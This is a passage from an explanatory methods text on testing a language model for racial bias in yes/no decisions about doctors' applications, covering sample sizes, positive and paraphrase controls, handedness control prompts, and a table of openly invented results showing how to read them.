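Here *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between matched versions, and *n* is the number of applications. If *s* is 20 percentage points, 50 applications are enough to detect a gap of about 8 points, and detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 126. Subtracting the handedness gap requires about twice as many applications for the same precision, if both gaps vary equally and independently. Running each prompt more often reduces random variation in the answers but can't replace a wider range of applications.

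The analysis starts with the positive control, which cuts seven years of experience. If that doesn't lower the rate of "yes", the summaries probably leave the model no real decision to make, and a null result for race would be weak evidence that race has no effect.

For the paraphrase baseline, the tester next calculates the average signed shift for each of the 19 paraphrases and compares the sizes of these averages with the racial gap. If the gap were another wording effect of the same kind, it would have a one-in-twenty chance of being the largest of the 20. Signed averages avoid the problem with DiscrimEval, where random shifts in both directions could mask a consistent one.

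A gap that passes still needs the controls for marking. In this table of invented results, the model says "yes" to 70% of the unspecified applications in every row:

| Right-handed | Left-handed | Race not recorded | White | Black | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | No difference detected, down to the size the test could find |
| 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% | Any added detail lowers the rate, with no sign of a racial gap |
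| 70% | 70% | 64% | 64% | 64% | Mentioning race lowers the rate, with no sign of a gap between groups |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 62% | The model disfavours doctors labelled Black |
| 62% | 70% | 70% | 62% | 70% | Stating a default lowers the rate, so the gap is probably spurious |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 62% | 70% | The model disfavours White doctors or reacts to the word "White" |
| 62% | 70% | 70% | 62% | 62% | There is probably a hidden gap of 8 points against Black doctors |

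In the last row, a test with only the two explicit prompts would find equal treatment. The handedness prompts suggest that "a White doctor" loses 8 points for stating a default. "A Black doctor" scores just as low without stating a default, so its low score probably has another cause. This assumes that stating a default lowers the score by the same amount for race as for handedness.

The separate terms and the names help interpret the less certain rows. If "a White doctor" scores 62% but "a European American doctor" scores 70%, the lower score is more likely due to the word than the group. If names typical of White applicants also score 62%, a group effect becomes the better explanation, since those applications contain no race word. If "a Black doctor" scores 62% while "an African American doctor" scores 70%, the tester should report the two results separately, because averaging them to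 66% would hide the difference.

Tests using names can also give different results from tests using labels. Suppose the model disfavours doctors labelled Black but treats names typical of Black and White applicants alike. If the model, when asked, usually guesses race correctly from the names, the gap depends on the label, and a clinic whose forms don't mention race may never see it. If the model usually answers "unknown", the name test hasn't measured the group effect, and the clinic can't rely on leaving race off the form, because an application may reveal it more clearly, such as through membership of a Black medical association.
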